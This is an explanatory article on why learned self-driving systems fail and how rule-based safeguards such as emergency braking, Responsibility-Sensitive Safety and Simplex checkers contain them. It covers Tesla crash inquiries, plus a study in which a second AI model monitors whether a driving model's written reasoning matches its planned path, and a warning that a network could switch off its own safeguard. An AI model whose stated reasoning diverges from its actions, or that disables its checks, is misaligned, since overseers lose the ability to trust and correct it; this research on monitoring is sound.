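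Networks can cope with some visible changes. Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with textures such as snow and stickers, and three of the four strongest systems stopped as well as before. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign violations in 33% of scenes, up from 6%. It usually still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator counts as a violation. This is much less alarming than missing the sign, but few engineers would have predicted that snow on a sign would change where the car stops.

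### Can the network report its own uncertainty?

A car would not need to avoid all these failures if it could detect unfamiliar situations and slow down. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, is one way to detect them. If five networks all output a deceleration of about 3.6 metres per second squared, their agreement gives some reason to trust the command, but if two output 3.6 and three output zero, the disagreement is a warning. Another method, out-of-distribution detection, compares the current image, or the network's internal values for it, with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

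Both methods can help, but they are least dependable in unfamiliar situations, where they matter most. In tests on image classifiers, uncertainty estimates tend to get worse as the images differ more from the training data. Ensembles usually do better than single networks, but they get worse too. For driving, *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, says that the lack of a common test makes it impossible to compare robustness across methods. Guan and colleagues list planning under uncertainty among the field's open problems.

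Disagreement also reveals an error only if the networks don't all make the same one. Networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same misleading clue. If five networks all rely on the brake light, none will brake, and there will be no disagreement to detect. The four systems that failed at the wall in Fail2Drive have quite different designs, and two use information other than camera images, but an ensemble of all four might still have driven into it.

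Out-of-distribution detection can also flag harmless scenes and miss dangerous ones, because it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. A new advertisement on a bus is unfamiliar but harmless, while the woman stepping off the kerb may look like hundreds of pedestrians in the training data who stayed where they were. Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is too unfamiliar for the network to handle, and a detector catches 99% of such frames but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames, or just under three hours of driving at ten frames per second, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and one correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row before braking would prevent some of this, but it would also delay the response to a real danger.

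### Rules fail unpredictably too

Rule-based planners aren't subject to causal confusion, but they depend on correct information, and their rules can interact badly. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a modular system cannot recover if its perception module misses an object, and that its designers may not have modelled every possible obstacle.

The rule-based expert that Zhong and colleagues started with shows how sensible rules can conflict. It follows a planned route and usually brakes fully if it predicts a collision with another road user. In about 30% of the moments they examined before SimLingo's collisions, the expert's plan would still have led to a crash. Sometimes the car was too close to stop and had to steer around the other vehicle, but the expert could not leave its route. Stopping inside a junction can also leave the car in the path of crossing traffic. When the team gave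 the expert more options but restricted it to road users that SimLingo's camera could see, its score on long routes fell from 73 to 55. They attribute part of that drop to the restricted view.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based and learned planners. It tested planners designed for or trained on American and Singaporean roads, using 1,182 scenes recorded by drones in four German cities and San Francisco. Many of the scenes had dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists. A separate test on familiar roads added slowly varying errors to the steering and acceleration, like those a crosswind or a misaligned wheel might cause. The scores are out of 100.

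| Planner | How it works | Familiar roads | Unfamiliar cities | Familiar roads with strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |

The rule-based planner lost nearly half its score in the unfamiliar cities, mainly because it made only about half as much progress as the recorded drivers. Canevaro and colleagues describe this as failing conservatively. Their description is fair compared with Diffusion Planner, which caused collisions in 21% of scenes, but the rule-based planner still caused collisions in 11%. All five planners received lists of objects instead of camera images, so the test excludes perception errors, which would also affect rule-based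 planners.

CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, did much better than the imitation planners in both tests. Its training includes mistakes that good drivers seldom make, so it practices recovering from them. Its reward also doesn't depend on copying a driver, which removes the incentive to rely on clues such as the brake light. In *DriveMLP* (2026), a planner trained by reinforcement learning similarly lost much less of its score under random steering and acceleration errors than Diffusion Planner did.

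These results probably make CaRL look somewhat better than it is, because its reward closely matches the benchmark's scoring. It also caused a collision in 11% of the unfamiliar scenes, the same share as the rule-based planner. When the other simulated cars reacted to the car being tested, CaRL's collision rate rose to 16%, while the rule-based planner's fell to 10%.

The evidence on scale is more mixed. Codevilla and colleagues found that larger networks reacted better to traffic and traffic lights, but more data from the same simulated town did not help. Production fleets record much more varied driving than that, so additional fleet data may help more.

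It was hard to predict where either PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, or CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, would fail. On familiar roads, they scored within about one point of each other. In the new cities, PDM-Closed did worst in Sindelfingen, where it scored 27.2 and CaRL scored 73.5. CaRL did worst in Munich, where it scored 57.6, almost the same as PDM-Closed.

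## Why are a learned driver's failures hard to explain?

After a crash, investigators want to know which part failed and what would stop it from failing again. Suppose the car approaching the woman at the kerb starts to brake 1.2 seconds late. By then it has covered 17 of the 30 metres. The brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car hits her at about 30 km/h.

### Two searches for the same fault

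Suppose a car with a modular stack brakes too late for a pedestrian, and an engineer checks the log (the numbers here are invented). The perception module listed the pedestrian 30 metres ahead from the start, but with a confidence of only 0.35, and the planner ignores any object below 0.5. After 1.2 seconds the confidence reached 0.52, which triggered the stopping rule, and the car braked. The engineer can replay the same object list with the threshold set at 0.3 and confirm that the rule would have triggered in time. The engineer can then replay a thousand hours of other drives to count how often the lower threshold would make the car brake for bins and shadows.

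This explanation is incomplete, because the perception module is usually a neural network too, and the log doesn't show why its confidence was low. But the engineer knows which part to retrain and can change the threshold in the meantime. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), a survey of explanation methods, describes this traceability as an advantage of modular designs.

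The end-to-end car's log contains the camera images and an output of 0.4 metres per second squared, when the car needed 3.6, but no confidence value or threshold to inspect. The engineer can use the same calculation as training to find how a small change to each weight would have changed the output, but this gives a separate number for every weight, and no single weight is at fault. If the 250,000 weights of a network as small as DAVE-2 shared the missing 3.2 metres per second squared equally, each would account for about 0.000013.

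The engineer can also look for the cause in the training data. Perhaps the recordings contain few people in dark coats at dusk, or perhaps the network learned to brake only when the car was already slowing, a case of causal confusion. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. To test whether a group of recordings caused the late braking, the engineer could retrain the network without it. But Codevilla and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change how a network drives, so a single retrained network would prove little. The engineer would have to train several networks for each suspected group.

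### Why a fix needs a full retest

The usual remedy is to add examples of pedestrians stepping into the road and retrain. A network with only two weights shows how this can change something else. Let its deceleration be

y = w₁a + w₂b

where a is 1 if there is a narrow upright shape beside the road, and b is 1 if that shape is moving towards the lane. Suppose w₁ is 0.4 and w₂ is 2.2. For the woman stepping off the kerb, both inputs are 1, so y is 2.6, which is 1.0 too low. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so both weights rise by 0.5 and y becomes 3.6. But a lamp post also has a = 1, with b = 0. The car used to brake at 0.4 metres per second squared for lamp posts, and now it brakes at 0.9.

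Developers can limit such side effects by mixing old examples with the new ones, as Zhong and colleagues did when they retrained SimLingo. If the mix includes lamp posts that the driver ignored, training moves w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 3.6, and the driver then gets both cases right. This works only for situations in the mix. In a real network, millions of weights serve many situations at once, so nobody can list all the other behaviours a change has affected, and the developers have to repeat all their earlier tests.

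### Heat maps, edited scenes and intermediate outputs

One way to look for causes inside a network is to make a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of the image by its influence on the output. Engineers can make one by tracing the output back through the layers, or by altering patches of the image and measuring how much the output changes. For the late brake, the map might highlight a parked van instead of the woman. Even if it highlights her, the engineer learns only that those pixels influenced the output, not whether the network treated them as a pedestrian or a pole.

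In 2017, NVIDIA engineers tested one kind of heat map on their PilotNet steering network. Shifting only the highlighted parts of the image sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect, so the map had highlighted most of what mattered for steering.

Other heat maps have failed a simple test. In 2018, researchers replaced trained weights in image classifiers with random numbers, which should change any map that reflects what the network has learned. The maps from some popular methods barely changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. So a map that outlines a pedestrian may reflect the edges in the image more than what the network has learned.

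To test a counterfactual edit, an engineer changes one thing in the scene and runs the network again. If the car brakes on time when the woman's coat is white instead of dark, the coat's colour mattered in that scene. This is more direct evidence than a heat map because the engineer sees the driving output change. But the edit must not alter anything else. For example, an engineer who relied on the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues dropped would have blamed fog for an effect that the formula caused.

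In a simulator, the engineer can change the object itself and redraw the scene, which avoids most such errors. But someone still has to guess the right edit, and the roadworks in Fail2Drive showed how hard that is.

Intermediate outputs, such as object lists and maps, can help an engineer locate the fault. If the list places the woman 30 metres ahead, the cameras and early layers captured her, and the engineer can look for the fault later in the system. But the path may not have depended on the list. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect objects, yet its planned paths got only slightly worse. That test used mostly straight driving, so it reveals little about pedestrians.

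### Written reasoning

Vision-language-action models seem to offer something better, because they write down a reason for each manoeuvre. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, might write "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red" and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, describe each planning step as

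(cₜ, τₜ) = f(o≤ₜ, ℓ)

Here cₜ is the text and τₜ is the path. The inputs are o≤ₜ, which consists of the camera images and the car's own motion up to that moment, and ℓ, a fixed written instruction. The model generates the text piece by piece, each based on the inputs and the text so far. The path can depend directly on the images and the car's motion as well as on the text, so it can contradict the text.

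Training can make a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its actions less likely. NVIDIA trained an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, with a reward for agreement between the two. That reward applies only during training, so a separate check would have to detect any mismatch on the road.

The evidence on whether a model's written reasoning influences its planned path is mixed. Song and colleagues found that replacing a model's reasoning with an incompatible decision hardly affected its driving score. But Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, VLADriveBench, which found that altering the reasoning changed Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's. They also cite an experiment that disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The planned path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reasoning changed as when it stayed the same. The reasoning may have influenced the path, or the more serious disturbances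 may have changed both.

### Comparing the text with the path

Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives and collected 150 pairs of text and path. They first judged the text without looking at the path. They counted a text as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasoning made sense.

Fifty of the 150 texts failed, and 43 of those contained a claim that the images did not support, such as that the car was keeping its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" when that vehicle was in the next lane. The text was reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, where the model must identify the lanes and determine whether there is a gap.

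The researchers then checked whether the planned path carried out the manoeuvre in each of the 100 reliable texts. In 26 cases it did not. The model might write that it would change lanes but plan to stay in its lane, or write that it would stop but plan only to slow down. So the model both gave a sound reason and planned the manoeuvre it described in only 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half.

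They also judged separately whether each path would be dangerous:

| Reliable texts | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the text | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches the text | 2 | 72 |

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning. About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 12% to 48% and 0% to 9%) do not overlap. Still, most mismatched paths were safe, and two unsafe paths matched their text.

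Mismatches between a model's text and its path are hard to detect automatically. In one example, the model wrote that it would move slightly left to avoid a bin, and the car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction in which the car had been pointing. A check based only on that direction could wrongly report a mismatch.

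Yu and colleagues therefore gave a second AI model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, it found 18 and raised 15 false alarms. It was less precise at detecting danger, flagging 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

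Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, while one of the judges, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms on the matching pairs. Checking only some of the plans might be enough, since consecutive plans overlap, but the researchers did not test this.

These percentages apply to one model in one simulator. The team chose scenes for variety, so the rates could be quite different in everyday driving. One person labelled most of the pairs. The monitors also need reliable text to start from, and here people had already removed the unreliable third by hand. Even a perfect match between the text and the path would not prove that the model followed its reasoning, because the two could agree for separate reasons.

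### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

Investigators of real crashes first have to establish what the car did. This can be difficult, as in the two inquiries that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened into the driving behavior of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA began the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

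The suspected defect is in a function that should recognise when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the function in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

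Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By the company's own analysis, if the cars had had the update, it might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

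The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before customers began receiving the end-to-end version 12 in January 2024. NHTSA's summaries give no dates or software versions for the other eight crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash. Until Tesla's answers are public, the nine crashes cannot show whether end-to-end driving made the problem better or worse.

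In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term the company often uses in its internal documents on performance. In software, a regression usually means that something that worked before an update no longer does, as when the car started braking for lamp posts. Tesla may use the word differently. NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards. These are questions rather than findings, and Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

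### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened the other inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes. The reports listed 23 injuries and no deaths.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a car with FSD engaged ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before setting off again. Drivers also complained that FSD had entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in.

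Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the failure might be repeatable. If so, engineers could return to the junction, change one thing at a time and see when the car stopped obeying the light. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at this junction, but does not describe what Tesla did. A repair at one location could work without revealing why the car set off on red, and the same fault could then appear elsewhere.

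NHTSA followed up with detailed questions in December 2025 and later extended Tesla's deadline for some of them to 23 February 2026, according to its record of extensions (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla explained that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated items and that its staff still had 8,313 records to review by hand. The opening document covers every version of FSD and does not identify the version in each incident, so it does not show which crashes, if any, predate the end-to-end software.

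### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are harder still to explain. On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry hit it from behind and pushed it into another lorry, killing the car's 43-year-old driver. The next day, the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck ran into another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, killing the Tesla's driver.

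The news site Electrek linked both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, it matched the Florida crash to a report by place, month, car model and time of day. That report lists the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". In both reports, Tesla redacted the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain, calling this confidential business information.

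The public record therefore does not establish why either car stopped. It also doesn't show whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an end-to-end network was driving. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* names Autopilot in its headline, but according to the article, it is impossible to identify which system was in use.

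Electrek suggests phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but acknowledges that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was engaged. The "Verified Engaged" entry is consistent with both explanations. Carmakers have to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the entry alone does not show that the system stopped the car.

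### Opaque networks and withheld data

Much of what remains unexplained in these cases is due to Tesla's confidentiality, not to neural networks. Tesla could disclose the software version and the crash description, and according to Electrek, Tesla's report on the Florida crash indicates that the company has data from the car. Even if the car had a modular stack with a fully readable log, the public would know no more as long as Tesla kept the log confidential.

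Even Tesla may lack some of the information. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. Better record-keeping would solve such problems whatever kind of software drives the car.

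The network's opacity matters only after the data have shown what the car did. In the Florida crash, the records might show that the driver pressed the brake pedal, or that the system stopped the car because the driver no longer responded. Either would largely explain why it was standing there. But if the records showed that an end-to-end network had braked to a stop on an empty road, Tesla's engineers would have to explain why. They could replay the camera images, produce heat maps and edit the scene until the network drove on, and still might not know what in its training had made it stop.

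## How does a rule-based safeguard under a learned driver work?

A safeguard is a simple rule-based part that checks or overrides the learned driver while the car is moving. Suppose the network brakes far too gently for the woman at the kerb. The safeguard compares her distance with the car's stopping distance and brakes harder if necessary. It works even if nobody can explain whether the network's error came from her dark coat, a misleading clue in the training data or an unlucky random seed.

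If a small program can always stop the car before it hits something in its lane, developers can show that the car won't run into things ahead by checking that program, its sensors and the brakes, instead of the whole network. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) calls such a set of parts a "small trusted base". Developers could then retrain the network every month without having to show again that the car won't run into things ahead.

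The claim covers only the danger the program checks for. A program that brakes for obstacles ahead gives no protection if the network steers into the oncoming lane.

### Simplex, doer and checker

The idea is older than today's learned drivers. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis, summarises it as an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha and his colleagues had called this architecture Simplex since at least 1998. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, divides it into a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple fallback that performs worse but is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches between them.

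Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose one program sorts quickly but is complicated and may contain bugs, and a slower one is short enough to prove correct. A checker tests whether the fast program's output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails this check or takes too long to arrive, the slower program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program has bugs.

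Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed a similar separation for autonomous vehicles because the algorithms that provide high-level autonomy are so hard to certify. In their slides, they assign every safety requirement to a monitor that contains no machine learning and shuts the system down if its outputs or state become unsafe. Failures of the learned part then become "drivability problems", in which the car may stop when it should have driven on but should not hit anyone.

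Koopman has since called the two parts the doer and the checker. He suggests testing a design by supposing that the doer is malicious and knows everything about the system. If the doer could cause a crash despite the checker, it also has to meet strict safety requirements. For example, many cars let a driver cancel automatic braking by pressing hard on the accelerator. This makes sense for a human driver, but a network that could send the same signal could switch off its own safeguard.

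### How automatic emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most familiar safeguard of this kind. Designs differ, but a typical system repeats the following steps many times per second:

1. Radar, cameras or both detect possible obstacles ahead.
2. Software tracks each object over successive measurements, so that one false reading doesn't trigger the brakes, and estimates whether the object is in the car's path.
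3. The system estimates the closing speed. Radar can measure it directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal.
4. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and compares the result with a threshold.
5. If the time is short, it warns the driver.
6. If the time gets shorter still and the driver has not reacted enough, it brakes.

Software can also estimate the time to collision from a camera, by measuring how fast an object's image grows. If the image of a car widens from 50 to 51 pixels in a tenth of a second, the collision is about 5 seconds away. But if the software measures 52 pixels by mistake, the estimate drops to 2.5 seconds. Tracking the object over more images reduces such errors, but a car moving at 25 metres per second travels another 2.5 metres in every extra tenth of a second. A collision warning is useful only if a person is supervising.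 If a learned driver is in control and nobody is at the wheel, the safeguard can skip the warning and brake.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, towards a stationary car. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs

25 × 0.3 + 25² / (2 × 8) = 7.5 + 39.1 = 46.6 metres

to stop, so the system has to trigger the brakes when the time to collision is 1.9 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 85.6 metres and the brakes have to come on at 3.4 seconds.

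The engineer has to choose a threshold, and the car may not be able to measure how slippery the road is. The table shows what three thresholds would do in this example.

| Brakes triggered at | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 85.6 metres (3.4 seconds) | Stops with 39 metres to spare | Just stops |
| 46.6 metres (1.9 seconds) | Just stops | Hits the car at 64 km/h |
| 30 metres (1.2 seconds) | Hits the car at 59 km/h | Hits the car at 76 km/h |

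The earliest threshold would cause the most false activations, although it looks best in the table. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about one second at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, so a driver at this speed can still steer around the stationary car from about 25 metres away. Braking at 85.6 metres would therefore interrupt many drivers who were about to change lanes, and braking at 46.6 metres would still interrupt some.

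An early decision also requires a longer prediction. On a bend with a radius of 400 metres, the road curves 2.7 metres away from a straight line over a distance of 46.6 metres, and 9.2 metres over 85.6. If the system misjudges the curvature by 10%, its predicted path is off by about 0.3 metres at the shorter distance and 0.9 metres at the longer. The larger error could be enough to put a car parked on the verge in the predicted path. Engineers therefore often let AEB act late and accept that it will sometimes only slow the car before a crash, not prevent the crash.

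Time to collision also misses one kind of danger. If two cars drive at 30 metres per second with 10 metres between them, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, but the car behind could not react in time if the one in front braked hard. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, by Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, therefore adds time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, or a third of a second in this example.

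Their "safety cage" limits a neural network that controls the accelerator and brake in simulated motorway driving. The network's output, y_network, runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. The cage calculates the least braking that the situation requires, y_cage, and the car receives

y = min(y_network, y_cage)

If the network outputs −0.1 and the cage requires −0.6, the car brakes at −0.6. The cage doesn't change an output of −0.8, because the network is already braking harder than required. Kuutti and colleagues tuned the thresholds in simulation to prevent collisions and minimize unnecessary interventions.

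### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Automatic emergency braking usually acts when a crash is close. A safeguard can also act earlier, by making the car keep enough distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The researchers, who work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage alone.

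For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols mean:

- v_r: the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance
- v_f: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b: the least that the rear car will brake afterwards
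- B: the most that the front car might brake

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, in which it is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 3 metres per second squared, b at 4 and B at 8. Then

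d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

Prebet and colleagues' condition for their neural car controller follows the same logic, with the reaction time handled separately.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision starts with one such episode. Because the front car brakes harder, once both cars have the same speed, the rear car is faster from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. Every later episode also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument covers a drive of any length.

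The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. It also assumes that the rear car responds within ρ, can brake at b on the road it is on, and has the correct distances and speeds. The rule doesn't cover a front car that stops instantly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives the example of a car hit by a comet, but a more ordinary cause is a collision with a stationary lorry. The rear car would then need 139 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. Braking at 8, it would need 77 metres, so the gap of 83 metres would be just enough on a dry road but not on a wet one.

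More cautious assumptions would make the car harder to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with an unlimited value for B, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Even 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, while drivers commonly learn to leave two. In dense traffic, other cars would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. If the engineer assumes that the car can always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 42 metres, but the guarantee no longer holds on a road too wet to brake that hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle these values.

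RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. It is meant only to keep the car from causing crashes, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. Hasuo notes that each type of driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of types. Where no rule applies, the learned driver still controls the car, but RSS does not check it.

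### Ways to intervene

A safeguard can reject a path that the learned driver proposes, change the driver's command slightly, or take over.

Rejecting a path, often called a veto, takes little code, but it guarantees nothing unless the car has a safe alternative. Jain and colleagues' check had no safe alternative when all 32 candidate paths failed.

Engineers can make the smallest sufficient change to a command with a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that is positive while the car has room to spare and zero at the limit of safety. For a pedestrian in the path at distance d, it could be

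h = d − m − v²/2b

where m is a safety margin, v is the car's speed and b its hardest braking. The safeguard limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how early the safeguard acts. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If u is the car's deceleration, the condition works out as

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

The safeguard applies the value of u closest to the network's output that satisfies this condition.

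Suppose the woman steps into the path of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with b at 7 metres per second squared, m at 3 metres and α at 1 per second, and ignore the delay before the brakes act. When the car is 30 metres from her, h is 13 metres and the car must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more. If the network outputs 0.4, the safeguard raises it to 0.5. If the car were still going at 14 metres per second 24 metres from her, the minimum would be 3.5, and at 17 metres it would be the full 7. A network that braked at 4 from the start would stop the car 5.5 metres short of her without the safeguard intervening.

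The intervention is smooth, but engineers have to find a suitable function h for each danger. This is harder when several dangers combine, for example when braking for the woman would cause the car behind to hit this one. Kuutti and colleagues' cage also makes the smallest change that meets its limit, but they set that limit by tuning thresholds, so the cage has no such proof.

The third option is to hand control to a fallback planner, as in Simplex. Hasuo shows how RSS fits this design. The switch monitors the safe distance, and when the car is about to violate it, the fallback carries out the proper response. Once the gap is safe again, the learned driver regains control. In the situations that the rules cover, the safety of the whole system depends on the switch and the fallback.

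The simplest fallback is to brake in the lane, which is easy to analyse but not always safe, for example inside a junction. A fallback that can also swerve has more ways to avoid a collision, so it can let the learned driver continue for longer before intervening. But it must also check the neighbouring lane, and every such addition makes the safeguard more complex.

### Why the switch has to come early

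A bad sorting result does no harm because the slow program can start again from the original list, but a car can't return to where it was two seconds ago. So the safeguard has to act while the car can still manoeuvre safely.

At 14 metres per second, the car needs 24 metres to stop safely for the woman, including the 7 metres it travels before the brakes act and a 3-metre margin. If the safeguard takes over at 20 metres, the car has 13 metres left when the brakes act, one metre less than it needs to stop. It hits her at about 13 km/h, even though the fallback works correctly. A rule based on distance alone, such as "never come within 3 metres of a pedestrian", would trigger far later, when no brakes could keep the car outside that distance.

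Even 24 metres is slightly too late, because the learned driver controls the car between the safeguard's checks and might accelerate. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart and the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it would cover 1.4 metres and reach 14.3 metres per second before the next check. To allow for this, the safeguard has to take over at about 26 metres. The acceleration term in the RSS formula serves the same purpose.

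A safeguard that vetoes paths must also plan ahead. One solution is to approve a path only if the car could still stop safely after following its first part, and to keep that stopping manoeuvre ready. If the learned driver's next path fails the check, the car carries out the stop already approved.

The safeguard has to act before it can detect whether the learned driver will brake, so it intervenes in some situations that would have ended well. Reducing these interventions would require either a better fallback or stronger assumptions about the learned driver, and stronger assumptions would make the safety argument depend on the network again.

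### What can be proved about the safeguard

Engineers can verify code like this because it has few inputs and an exact rule. The RSS formula for following another car uses one distance, two speeds and four constants. When several cars are nearby, the safeguard calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest. If the limit is 1 metre per second squared for one car and −2 for another, the safeguard brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

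Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that the software could consider each surrounding car separately. If the rules also made a car speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, they could require it to accelerate and brake at the same moment, and the software would have to consider all the cars together.

In 2022 Hasuo noted that the proofs of RSS rules had been done by hand, where mistakes are easy to make in complicated situations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof for the distance between cars along a lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Its method then translates the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof, so the result also applies to the program.

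The car must also carry out the safeguard's decisions accurately. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the controller that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The controller contains no neural network, but its properties were still hard to prove directly with the theorem prover KeYmaera X because its detailed model includes trigonometric functions.

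Ishii instead proved properties of a simpler model, in which a vehicle heads for one target point. The model allows any steering and acceleration within stated limits, so the proof doesn't depend on how the real controller calculates them. As long as the commands are within those limits, the vehicle stays in a narrow band around the curve to its target and, if it reaches the target, is moving at an acceptable speed. Ishii also proved that if the target lies ahead and the vehicle is moving forward, some sequence of commands will bring it there.

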